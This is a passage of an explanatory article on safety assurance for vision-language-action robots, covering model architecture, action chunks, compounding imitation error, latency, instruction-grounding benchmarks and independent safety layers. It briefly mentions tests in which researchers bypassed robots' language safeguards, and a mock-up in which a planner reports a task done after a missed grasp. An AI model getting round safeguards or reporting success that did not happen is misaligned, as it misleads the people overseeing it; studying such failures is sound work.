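# Safety assurance for vision-language-action robots in warehouses, surgery and driving

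## What vision-language-action robots are and what safety assurance means

A vision-language-action model, or VLA model, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs a robot's movements. Google DeepMind established the approach in 2023 with RT-2, which learned from pictures and text on the web before its developers trained it to produce robot movements as well. VLA models now control single arms, two-armed workstations and humanoids. Safety assurance means establishing good grounds for believing that a machine will not hurt people in a stated use. Engineers have done this for factory machinery for decades, mostly by knowing in advance what the machine will do. But a VLA model learns the rule that turns an image into a movement from examples, and engineers can't simply inspect the network to find that rule.

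People in the field disagree about what could replace that advance knowledge. Some would put an independent protective layer around the model. Others would train the model to avoid hazards, run monitors that catch a failure in progress, or demand a safety case, meaning a structured argument supported by evidence.

The problem is new in practice because most robots at work today still repeat one task, such as spray-painting cars (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). *What “Safe Robot” Means*, their paper, reports that around 5 million of these single-purpose industrial robots are in use. It puts humanoid shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026.

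### From camera image to motor command

When a warehouse worker tells a robot arm to "put the box on the lower shelf", the arm's VLA model receives those words, one or more camera images, and usually the arm's readings of its own joints, which roboticists call proprioception. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a VLA model small enough to run on the robot itself, lists exactly these inputs and gives the output as "robot actions as numerical values". *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), identifies three components that turn the inputs into actions.

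The visual encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Developers usually use an encoder already trained on captioned images, so that a patch of cardboard gets numbers close to those for the word "box". These encoders capture what objects are better than they capture shape and position, so many VLA models add a second encoder trained on images without captions. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits this second encoder with finer spatial detail.

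An adapter then converts the patches into the format that a language model uses for words, and the language backbone, a large transformer network, processes them together with the instruction. Here the word "lower" is linked to a specific part of the picture. The backbone outputs a block of numbers that represents the scene in light of the instruction. This block contains no written plan, and an engineer cannot look up the height of the shelf in it.

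The action decoder turns that block into commands. For a single arm, one command is typically seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Conventional control software converts these into motor currents. Decoders come in three main types.

With *action tokens*, the decoder divides the range of each number in a command into bins (RT-2 used 256) and picks one bin after another, the way a language model picks words. This reuses the language model unchanged, but the bins limit precision and generation time grows with the number of tokens. For sixteen commands of seven numbers each, the model must produce 112 tokens in sequence. Newer tokenizers shorten the sequence by compressing the whole movement first.

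In *direct regression*, a small network attached to the backbone outputs all the numbers that define the robot's action in one pass. This is fast, but it has trouble when good demonstrations differ. If half the demonstrators carried a box to the left of a post and half to the right, a network that minimises squared error will learn the average of the two routes, which runs into the post.

*Flow matching.* The decoder starts from random noise and turns it into a movement in a few steps. Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the mathematics compactly. Take a demonstrated movement $a$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and mix them in proportion $t$:

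$$a_t = t\,\epsilon + (1-t)\,a$$

The direction from the movement to the noise is $\epsilon - a$. During training the network $v$ receives the mixture $a_t$ and learns to predict that direction, by minimising $\lVert v(a_t,t) - (\epsilon - a)\rVert^2$. In use it runs the other way. It begins with pure noise at $t=1$ and takes $N$ small steps against the predicted direction,

$$a_{t-1/N} = a_t - \tfrac{1}{N}\,v(a_t,t),$$

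until it reaches a clean movement at $t=0$. Because the starting noise is random, the same scene can produce the left-hand route on one occasion and the right-hand route on another, each of them a complete route. That solves the problem of the post. It also means that one successful run in a given scene does not settle what the robot will do there next time.

Early VLA models generated actions as tokens, while more recent ones use flow matching or the closely related diffusion, as *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes. Tokens are still used. They are slow to generate, but fine-tuning with them seems to preserve more of what the backbone learned from the web, according to work that *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) reviews.

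### Action chunks

Modern VLA models usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, from a single observation. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before the model takes in a new image. Chunks make motion steadier and give the network time to compute, but they also create what Li and colleagues call a visual blind spot. A chunk of 50 commands, sent at 50 a second, lasts one second, and a person walking at an ordinary pace covers more than a metre in that time. If the arm has begun a one-second reach toward the lower shelf and a worker kneels there halfway through, the arm will complete the reach unless something outside the model stops it.

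The arm can also jerk between chunks, because the model generates each chunk separately and standard training doesn't make the speed at the end of one match the speed at the start of the next. When Lv and colleagues added a training term that favours smooth curves, average success on four real-robot tasks rose from 63.4% to 90.0%.

### Learning by imitation

Engineers call the learned rule from observation to action a policy, and write it as a probability:

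$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

This is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to action $a_t$, given the observations $o$ up to that moment and the instruction $l$. Some models get only the latest observation, so a worker who has just stepped behind a shelf is no longer in the input.

Most VLA models learn this policy by imitation, also called behaviour cloning. People carry out tasks, often by steering the robot remotely, while the system records images, instructions and movements. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, by minimising

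$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\Big]$$

over the demonstrations $\tau$ in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. If the model gave the demonstrator's action a probability of one half, that step adds 0.69 to the loss; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. (Regression and flow decoders replace the logarithm with a measure of distance, to the same end.)

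Robot training datasets are large for robotics but tiny compared with the web. Li and colleagues describe the best-known shared collection, Open X-Embodiment, as roughly one million demonstrations on 22 types of robot from 21 institutions. For its earlier RT-1 model, Google used 13 robots over 17 months to collect 130,000 demonstrations. The model therefore learns what a box or a shelf is mostly from the web, and learns how to move from a much narrower set of situations.

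This loss has no term for harm. Missing the shelf by five centimetres and striking a hand five centimetres from the shelf can produce the same loss if both movements are equally far from what the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator never had to pull back from a kneeling colleague, the demonstrations contain no example of it. Developers can add later training that penalises bad outcomes, but trials on real robots are expensive, and a robot that tries unsafe movements can do damage while it learns.

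### One model directing another

A VLA model handles instructions that take seconds or minutes to carry out. For longer jobs, developers add a second model to direct it. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this arrangement as common in humanoids. Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, is a well-documented example. It pairs a VLA model with Gemini Robotics ER 2, an embodied reasoning model. This is a vision-language model that plans, monitors and instructs the VLA model but does not move the robot itself. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a humanoid was asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in place.

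The link between the levels is plain text. Developers register the VLA model as a tool that ER 2 can call, much as a chatbot might call a search engine (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), a report on the previous generation, gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. The upper model checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the VLA model to pack the rain jacket. The VLA model breaks this into movements of a few seconds each.

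The upper level is slow compared with a moving arm. Developers can send ER 2 at most one video frame a second, and a frame alone does not make it respond. Google's developer guide, *Robotics with streaming*, recommends a "heartbeat", in which the program sends the latest frame with a short prompt about once a second. ER 2 then lets the current step continue, issues the next instruction, or ends the task. When Hansen and Xu asked ER 2 to sort video frames into five bands of progress through a task, it was right 57.4% of the time. It did much better at finding the moment of a key event, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of a second is tolerable for noticing that the box has reached the shelf, but far too long for stopping an arm before it reaches a hand. ER 2 can order a stop when a person comes near, and Google DeepMind tests that ability. But the model card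 for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare and transportation.

People can read the text passed between the levels, and software can check it. But "put the box on the lower shelf" sounds harmless even if a worker is kneeling there. If the upper model has detected the worker, the worker's presence affects the movement only if that model withholds or rewords the instruction, or if the VLA model responds to the worker in its own images. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, which followed in November 2026, keeps the split and runs on cloud servers, which adds delay.

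### Three kinds of system that evidence can confuse

Research on "AI robots" covers several different machines, and a finding about one may not carry over to another.

VLA models output robot actions directly, whereas a language-model planner outputs only words or function calls, which a conventional controller turns into movement. In a minimal example, Google's *Task orchestration* gives ER 2 a photograph of a blue block and an orange bowl, along with two functions, one to move an arm to given coordinates and one to open or close the gripper. ER 2 calls them in a sensible order and reports that the block is in the bowl. The robot is a mock-up whose functions always return "success". If a real arm's functions did the same, then after a missed grasp the program would still lower the empty gripper into the bowl and report that the task was done.

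Some learned robots have no language model. Diffusion Policy, an influential method from before VLA models became popular, generates movements from camera images by the kind of denoising described above and takes no instructions. Like VLA models, it uses imitation learning and action chunks, but it lacks their knowledge from the web.

When researchers trick a planner into ordering something dangerous, they test its choice of orders, not whether an arm would collide with someone while carrying out a safe one. A collision rate for a robot without a language model doesn't measure how often a VLA model misreads an instruction. Results from combined systems need particular care. Hansen and Xu tested ER 2's direction of robots with a real VLA model, with a simulated one, and with a person steering the robot remotely. A score from the remotely steered tests measures the planner's performance combined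 with a human operator's.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a moving arm near a person or a heavy box above someone's feet. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so the success rates developers quote don't measure risk by themselves. Rachman and colleagues note that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Those mistakes might all be boxes set down crooked, which is a nuisance, or they might include a box dropped on a kneeling worker, which is an injury. To judge the risk, an assessor has to know which errors occur and who is nearby when they do.

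A safe state is a condition the system can enter after a failure without causing further harm. For an arm bolted to the floor, standing still usually qualifies. But a humanoid that cuts power to its legs falls over, possibly onto the person it stopped to protect, and an arm that releases its grip drops the box. Each machine and task therefore needs its own safe state, and at some points in a task there may be no good one.

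Functional safety aims to keep protective functions working even when parts of a system fail. For example, if a laser scanner stops a robot arm whenever a person comes within two metres, engineers wire the system so that losing the scanner's signal, as when a cable breaks, also stops the arm. They add a second channel in case the first fails undetected, and estimate how often both could fail together. Google DeepMind recommends such mechanisms for robots that run its on-device model, alongside an embodied reasoning model for dangers that depend on the meaning of an instruction or scene, and low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force.

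All of that protects against broken parts, but a robot can hurt someone even when every part works. If a joint sensor fails, the arm may swing into the worker by the shelf because the software has the wrong position for it. Replacing the sensor removes that danger. Now suppose that the sensor and camera work and the network computes exactly what its weights dictate, but its training never included a person kneeling beside a shelf, and the arm pushes the box into her. No part has failed, but the system's design was inadequate for the situation. Road-vehicle engineers call the prevention of this kind of harm "safety of the intended functionality" and treat it separately from functional safety.

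The line between a defect and an inadequacy is not always sharp (a mislabelled batch of training data could count as either), but a practical test is whether restoring the machine to its specification would remove the danger. For many of a VLA model's mistakes it would not, since no specification lists the right movement for every image. Duplicate hardware also does little against these mistakes. Two computers that run the same network on the same image will usually make the same mistake, so comparing their outputs will not reveal it.

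## How robot failures differ from chat-model failures

The language backbone of a VLA model is the same kind of network as a chatbot and shares some of its faults. Chat models describe things that do not exist, and vision-language models describe things that are not in the picture. TranSpread's *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real* (2026), a press release about a research survey, lists biased training data, weak visual encoders and poor matching between images and words as causes. If an embodied reasoning model reports a box that is not there, the arm it directs will close its gripper on air or on whatever is there instead. Robots can also misread instructions, as chatbots do. "Move the box by the door" can describe a box that stands by the door or a place to put one, and a robot that acts on the wrong reading moves the wrong thing. Li and colleagues also document tests in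 which researchers bypassed robots' language safeguards.

Much of what people have learned about chat models applies to robots. Robot failures differ from chat-model failures mostly in what happens between the error and the harm.

### Harm without an undo

A chatbot that states the wrong dose of a medicine causes harm only if someone believes the answer and acts on it, and a pharmacist or a filter may step in first. A robot arm that presses a crate against a worker's hand harms the worker directly. Li and colleagues make the same point about a misapplied surgical tool, whose damage no content filter can undo.

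Chat developers rely on releasing a model, collecting its bad answers and training against them, which they can do because most single bad answers do little damage. A robot developer can handle minor errors the same way, such as a box placed crookedly that somebody can straighten, but not errors that crush someone's fingers. Safeguards against severe errors have to work before or during the movement, when there may be very little time.

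### Answers that arrive too late

When a chatbot needs five more seconds, the user waits and the answer is as good as before. A robot's answer applies to a scene that keeps changing while the computer works. Take a robot that moves at 1 m/s and executes a half-second chunk without looking. It travels

$$1\ \text{m/s} \times 0.5\ \text{s} = 0.5\ \text{m}$$

before any new image can change its course. If the model also takes 0.2 seconds to compute the chunk, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime, the last command rests on an image 0.7 seconds old. The robot has covered 0.7 m since the camera took it. If a person is walking towards the robot at the same speed, the gap between them has shrunk by 1.4 m.

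*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how delay affects a robot's success. It took four tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, made the target objects move slowly, and added delays of up to 250 milliseconds, with 200 runs per condition. One task was to set a bowl down on a plate moving at 0.1 m/s. π0.5, a widely used VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded 71.5% of the time with no delay and 40.5% with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Success at picking a bowl off a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets barely moved, even a 200-millisecond delay lowered success by only a few percentage points, so a benchmark with stationary objects will hardly show the effect of delay.

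Part of the loss comes from stale images. If the robot executes $H$ commands per chunk, and the delay lasts as long as $L$ commands, the average age of the image behind a command is

$$\frac{H-1}{2} + L$$

measured in commands. The simulated robot executed five commands per chunk at 20 a second. Its commands therefore rested on images 100 milliseconds old on average even with no delay, and a delay of 100 milliseconds doubled that. In 200 milliseconds the plate moves 2 cm, and the bowl had to land within a 3 cm zone around its centre. A moving basket with an opening of 12.2 cm left much more room for error.

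The rest comes from pauses, because in the simplest set-up the robot holds still while the model computes. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, these pauses cut the arm's average approach speed by 34% in the basket task, and the arm fell behind. When Wen and colleagues let the arm carry on with its old commands while the model computed new ones, success with a basket moving at 0.1 m/s rose from 48.5% to 81.5%. This fix is sensible for a basket, but it removes the moments when the robot was at least standing still.

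Safety checks have to fit into the same time. Li and colleagues point out that a check that adds delay can make a correct decision useless. If a second model takes 200 milliseconds to review each chunk, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another 20 cm before the verdict has any effect.

### Running the model on a remote server

Large models need powerful processors, which a robot has to carry and power if they are on board. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that running the model on the robot can cut battery life by up to about 45%. Developers therefore often run the model elsewhere and send images and commands over a network, as Google DeepMind does with Gemini Robotics 2.5.

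Wen and colleagues simulated a bowl and a plate moving at 0.075 m/s and compared four arrangements, each with its best settings.

| Where the model runs | Delay | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the robot | 72.8 ms | 84.5% |
| Nearby server, Wi-Fi 7 | 37.8 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server, 5G, at most five requests a second | 42.9 ms | 82.0% |
| Distant cloud server, slow connection | 217.9 ms | 41.5% |

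The nearby server responded sooner than the robot's own computer because its faster processor saved more time than the network added. This seems to hold generally. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* reports up to threefold lower delay with a nearby server, and *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) concludes that on-board computing is faster only when the alternative is a slow mobile connection or a distant data centre. The important quantities are the total delay and how much it varies. According to *Offload or Overload* (2026), Wi-Fi delay ranges from a few milliseconds on an idle network to tens of milliseconds on a busy one, so in a warehouse full of robots, each robot's reaction time depends partly on how much data the others are sending.

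Longer delays can make a model fail most of the time. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) fed old images to OpenVLA-OFT, a model that succeeds on 93% to 99% of LIBERO tasks with fresh images. When the images were between one and ten control steps old, its success rate was at most 26.2% on any of the four groups of tasks. When they were up to 20 steps old, its highest success rate was 4.0%.

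In another test, a real arm handled moving objects with extra network delay. The success rate of VLASH, an existing method designed to cope with delay, fell from 90% to 30% with 400 milliseconds added and to zero with a full second. The proposed design stayed at 90% with 400 milliseconds added and fell to 70% with a full second. In this design, a large model in the cloud decides what to do, while a small network on the robot adjusts each movement to the current image. There were only ten trials per condition, so the exact percentages mean little, but seven successes against none at one second of added delay is a large difference.

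*Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, a thesis on two VLA models run from a remote cluster, reports outdated action chunks, waits between chunks, and arms whose physical state no longer matched the image their commands were based on. These problems don't appear when the policy runs in isolation, so a runtime monitor has to catch them while the arm is moving.

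The failures in these experiments were misplaced bowls and cubes, not injuries. But the geometry is the same for a hand as for a plate, and people walk several times faster than the fastest target in Wen and colleagues' main tests, which moved at 0.2 m/s.

### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

If a robot gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole task goes right is

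$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.366,$$

or about 37%. To finish the whole task 99% of the time, it would need about 99.99% on each step.

Assuming that steps fail independently is convenient but often wrong. A robot that misses a grasp can sometimes try again, which makes the true figure better. But a slip can also make the next step harder. If a gripper closes a centimetre off, it lifts the box at a tilt, and the tilted box blocks part of the camera's view. The model then receives an image unlike anything in its training data, so its next command is more likely to be wrong.

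Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classical account of how bad this can get. Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that a model will meet the same kinds of examples in use as in training. A policy that imitates demonstrations breaks this assumption, because its own actions determine what it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result compactly. Let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability that the policy $\pi$ departs from the demonstrator $\pi^*$, measured in the situations that the demonstrator visited. Then the expected total cost $J$ satisfies

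$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The chance that the policy makes a mistake at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that the demonstrator never visited, where $\epsilon$ no longer limits its error rate, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, up to $T$ steps. Multiplying the two gives the bound, $T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, independent errors would produce 0.1 wrong steps per task on average, while the bound allows 10. At the one-in-a-hundred rate of the first example, it allows all 100.

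This bound is a worst case that some problems do reach, but a particular robot may do far better. It also assumes that the policy learns only from recorded demonstrations, and it does not account for recovery from errors. Ross and colleagues prove a milder bound, $uT\epsilon$, for tasks where the demonstrator could recover from any slip at an extra cost of at most $u$, but $\epsilon$ must then be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Their method, DAgger, works towards this bound by running the learned policy, having the expert label the right action in each situation it reaches, and adding those labels to the training data. A real robot must therefore be allowed to make mistakes before the expert can label the right actions for the situations that follow.

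Compounding error may also affect chatbots, which train on other people's text and then continue their own. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) advanced the 2010 theory in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showing that accumulated error need grow only linearly with task length if training uses the logarithmic loss common in language models and the same network handles every step. Their result requires a consistent demonstrator whose behaviour the network can represent.

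A robot model that outputs a distance in centimetres is nearly always slightly off, whereas a chat model, which chooses from a list of words, can match its demonstrator exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these slight errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when the policy is smooth and deterministic, even in a physical system that damps disturbances by itself. This happens because demonstrations don't show how the system responds to corrections, and a correction that steadies one system can destabilise another that looks the same in the data. For systems that don't damp disturbances, such as a humanoid keeping its balance, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth.

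Most current VLA models fall outside the narrower theorem because they generate movements from random noise and execute them in chunks. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulation that both practices reduce the growth of errors. Researchers still dispute why chunks help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that chunks limit compounding error if the physical system damps disturbances. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) argues instead that chunks help because they base commands on earlier images, taken when less had gone wrong and the situation was closer to the training data.

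*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports a direct test of the damping condition, in which small errors were injected into a robot's actions in twelve manipulation tasks and tracked to see whether they grew. Situations in which an error clearly shrank were rare, and giving the policy a new observation seldom made a growing error shrink. The proof that favours chunks therefore depends on a condition that manipulation often fails to meet. Whatever explains the benefit of chunking, safety engineers face a trade-off, because a longer chunk may make the robot better at imitation but also makes it act for longer without new observations.

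Even a small change in a robot's task can sometimes hurt its performance. Wen and colleagues moved the starting positions of the targets in their simulated tasks, with no delay and almost no motion. GR00T N1.7, a VLA model from NVIDIA, had succeeded about 97% of the time on the original layouts, but on the new ones it dropped packages into the basket only 52% of the time. π0.5 still succeeded 93% of the time, so this weakness varies a great deal between models.

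### Innocent instructions and harmful movements

Much work on chat-model safety concerns dangerous requests, many of which can be caught by a filter that checks the request or the answer. A robot told "Hand me the knife" has received a harmless request and should comply, but it can still injure someone if it presents the blade first, moves its arm too fast or opens its grip at the wrong moment. A filter that checks only the words cannot distinguish a safe handover from a dangerous one.

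A robot's movements may also depend less on the words of its instructions than they appear to. *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ICBench, which is built from 30 LIBERO tasks. Each test leaves the scene unchanged but alters a word or two so that the instruction no longer fits it. For example, "pick up the black bowl" became "pick up the white bowl" in a scene with no white bowl. Other changes gave a false colour to the destination, or to both the object and the destination, or swapped a spatial word, such as "on" for "under". Each version ran 50 times on three models (π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT), and the score was how often the robot completed the *original* task. A model that followed its instructions should have scored near zero.

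With the correct instructions, the models succeeded 95.8% to 98.8% of the time across models and task groups. With contradictory instructions, they still completed the original task 76.4% to 99.8% of the time. In most conditions, the two rates differed by less than ten percentage points. When a real arm running π0 was asked for something the scene made impossible, it also frequently put the blue cube in the drawer as usual.

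Some of this is forgivable. A person asked for the white bowl might well bring a black one if it were the only bowl they could see. Putting a bottle on a cabinet when told to put it under the cabinet is harder to excuse.

The likely cause is the training data. If a scene nearly always comes with the same task, a model can learn to rely on the image alone, as *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) argues. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. Models that do respond to words may have learned a shortcut. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that had tied the word "red" to a downward movement. It followed spatial instructions perfectly but chose the right colour only 5% of the time when the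 layout changed.

These models do use language. One group of tasks in LIBERO keeps the objects and layout the same and varies only the goal. All three models in ICBench scored above 95% on it with correct instructions, which they could not have done without using the words. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) traces the effect of instructions inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both models reacted strongly to words of direction and to an empty instruction, but comparatively little to a mention of objects that were not there. They seem to use the words to select a familiar task, without checking whether the words match the scene.

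ICBench does not show what happens when the scene allows either of two instructions. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this for driving. It uses pairs of runs that start from an identical scene and differ only in the passenger's instruction, for example to turn left or to go straight on. Both options are safe and possible. A car that always turns left would complete one run in each such pair but never both. The benchmark has 64 pairs in the driving simulator CARLA, each in three wordings, and 30 more in scenes reconstructed from real roads. Software checks the whole trajectory, so "park in space B204" counts as completed only if the car ends up inside that space, at a valid angle, and stays there.

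In CARLA, 93.2% of successful runs were paired with a failed run, and no system completed more than 1.04% of its pairs. But success was rare overall, with the six main systems completing only 118 of 2,304 runs. A system that completed one request in twelve at random would also leave about 92% of its successes paired with a failure. The 93.2% figure alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a car that disregards the passenger from one that is bad at meeting strict criteria. Under looser criteria, the best system, SimLingo, completed 35.9% of the CARLA pairs, so language did control the car, though unreliably. In the reconstructed scenes, no system completed more than 6.7% of its pairs even under the looser criteria.

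Other results in the same work are harder to explain away. LMDrive completed 14 requests in all three wordings but never completed the opposite request. You et al. also gave four systems 441 pairs of instructions for recorded road scenes. Changing the instruction hardly changed the planned route. The systems' predicted routes for the two instructions in a pair lay between 0.18 and 0.36 m apart, whereas the reference routes lay 4.0 m apart on average.

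None of this made the cars drive badly. In the reconstructed scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions and never left the road, yet it completed no pairs. A car that ignores a request to change lanes and stays safely in its lane does no harm. The danger comes when people rely on instructions to control a robot, because a passenger who says "don't overtake the bus", or a worker who tells an arm to go around the other side, may have very little effect on how the machine moves.

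### When refusing or stopping is unsafe

A chatbot can always refuse a request without any direct physical effect. Refusing is usually harmless, though it can harm someone who needs, for instance, medical information. A robot has no equivalent option, because when its model produces no output, the arm still has to hold its position, go limp or continue moving, and each of these has physical effects.

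A reason to refuse may also arise after the robot has started a task. Suppose a robot and a person are carrying a table downstairs, and the robot's cameras detect a child on the steps below. Stopping abruptly would throw the weight onto the person, letting go would be worse, and continuing might hit the child. The right response is probably to slow down together and set the table on a step, which the robot must have learned to do beforehand. Similar problems arise in warehouses, in operating rooms and on roads.

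Current models are poor at such responses. Zhang and colleagues made π0 pay more attention to its instructions, and when these were contradictory, the arm hovered or closed its gripper on nothing. They count this as safe behaviour. It is safe with a small cube, but with a pan of hot oil, safety would depend on whether anyone was underneath. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues propose a more deliberate approach, in which the VLA model detects, before it acts, that an instruction refers to something absent.

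You et al. tested six situations in which literal obedience would be unsafe or impossible. LMDrive stayed out of danger in five but gave a complete and proper response in only two, both refusals. The six main systems had only three full successes between them, all refusals. No system succeeded in any of the 24 trials that called for a fallback or a restricted version of the request. The sample is small and the authors call it exploratory, but avoiding the forbidden action is clearly a separate ability from doing something useful instead.

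### The objection from software agents

Robots can now be compared not only with chatbots but also with software agents, which are language models that run commands, send messages and move money. An agent can permanently delete a company's only copy of its records in response to an innocent request to tidy up some files. Its early mistakes carry over into later steps, and if it stops halfway through moving a database, it may leave the data in a worse state than before. One could therefore argue that the main distinction is between systems that act, including robots, and systems that only talk.

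Robots and other software can both cause irreversible harm, though most of a robot's mistakes are easy to reverse. Both can also cause harm when responding to an innocent request.

Engineers can usually delay a software agent's action until someone approves it. They can hold a delete command for an hour, and the files will be unchanged. (Automated trading is an exception, with deadlines much like a robot's.) A swinging robot arm has to be stopped before anyone can review its movement, and stopping it has consequences of its own. Engineers can also test a software agent on a copy of the database and restore a backup if it fails. A robot developer can test in a simulator, but the simulator only approximates the warehouse, and restoring a backup can't undo an injury to someone there.

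A person or a program can check a command to delete a folder before it runs, because the command is text with a fixed meaning. A robot arm might instead receive seven numbers 50 times a second, and whether those numbers are dangerous depends on where somebody's hand is at that moment. Because the numbers are continuous, the exponential growth of error that Simchowitz and colleagues describe can apply to them, whereas error grows at most polynomially for a model that chooses among words.

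Approval steps and command checks that work for software agents also work reasonably well for an embodied reasoning model, because it issues commands as text, a second or more apart. They do not cover the movements that the VLA model generates between those commands. To stop those movements in time, a safeguard must measure distance, speed and force directly and respond faster than the VLA model does.

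## Limiting the robot with an independent safety layer

An independent safety layer is a protective system separate from the VLA model that can limit, change or stop the robot's actions. Its supporters accept that nobody can verify the model itself, and that findings about one version may not hold after further training. But engineers can thoroughly examine a laser scanner wired to stop an arm when anything comes within two metres, because it has few inputs and one rule, and they can work out what happens when each part breaks. The scanner also protects against causes of dangerous movement that nobody anticipated, because it stops the arm regardless of whether a stale image, a malicious prompt or something else sent it towards someone's hand.

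*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls the main attraction of a protective gate "separation". The safety case rests on the gate, so developers can retrain or replace the model behind it without repeating the argument. The paper says that nobody had stated precisely when this separation holds, and that a widely used way of certifying such gates breaks it. This could happen if engineers set a gate's thresholds from recordings of one model and the next model brings the robot into positions that the recordings don't include.

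A separate design is also less likely than a second copy of the network to share the model's mistakes. Nuclear engineers apply the same principle to ordinary software. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, reports that these engineers worry most about faults common to every copy of a program in digital control systems, and that their established defence is to use different designs.

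### Handing control to a verified controller

The best-known arrangement of this kind is Simplex, which *GURU* credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that does the work but comes with no guarantee, a simple safe controller that can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that selects which of the two is in charge. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. They have since applied it to aircraft, spacecraft and, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes, cars.

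Suppose a VLA model steers a wheeled robot towards a shelf at its top speed of 2 m/s, and the safe controller does nothing except brake at 2 m/s². The robot needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{2^2}{2\times 2} = 1\ \text{m}$$

to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can cover another 0.2 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch controllers while at least 1.2 m remains. It doesn't have to predict what the VLA model will do, only how much worse things could get before the next check.

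The safe controller's region of attraction is the set of situations from which it can still recover, and the monitor must switch to it before the robot leaves that region. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a cautious estimate of the region restricts the robot more than necessary. For example, if the brakes can manage 4 m/s² but the engineers can only prove 2 m/s², the monitor stops a robot travelling at 2 m/s half a metre too early. They therefore keep several safe controllers available and calculate the region for the current conditions while the robot runs. Their system kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults while a controller trained by imitation was driving it.

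### Keeping a protective distance

For an arm bolted to the floor, the safe controller can usually just brake. The monitor then has to know how far away a person must be for braking to work. The 2016 specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, whose contents have since moved into ISO 10218, calls this method speed and separation monitoring. With constant speeds, its protective distance is

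$$S_p = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_rT_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, which engineers assume is 1.6 m/s unless they measure it, and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the time the system takes to detect the person and order a stop, $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and $S_s$ is how far it travels while braking. $C$ allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the zone before the sensor detects it. The two $Z$ terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

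Take an arm that moves at 1 m/s and brakes evenly to a halt in 0.3 seconds, covering 0.15 m. Allow 0.2 m for $C$ and the $Z$ terms together. With a certified scanner and controller that react in 0.1 seconds,
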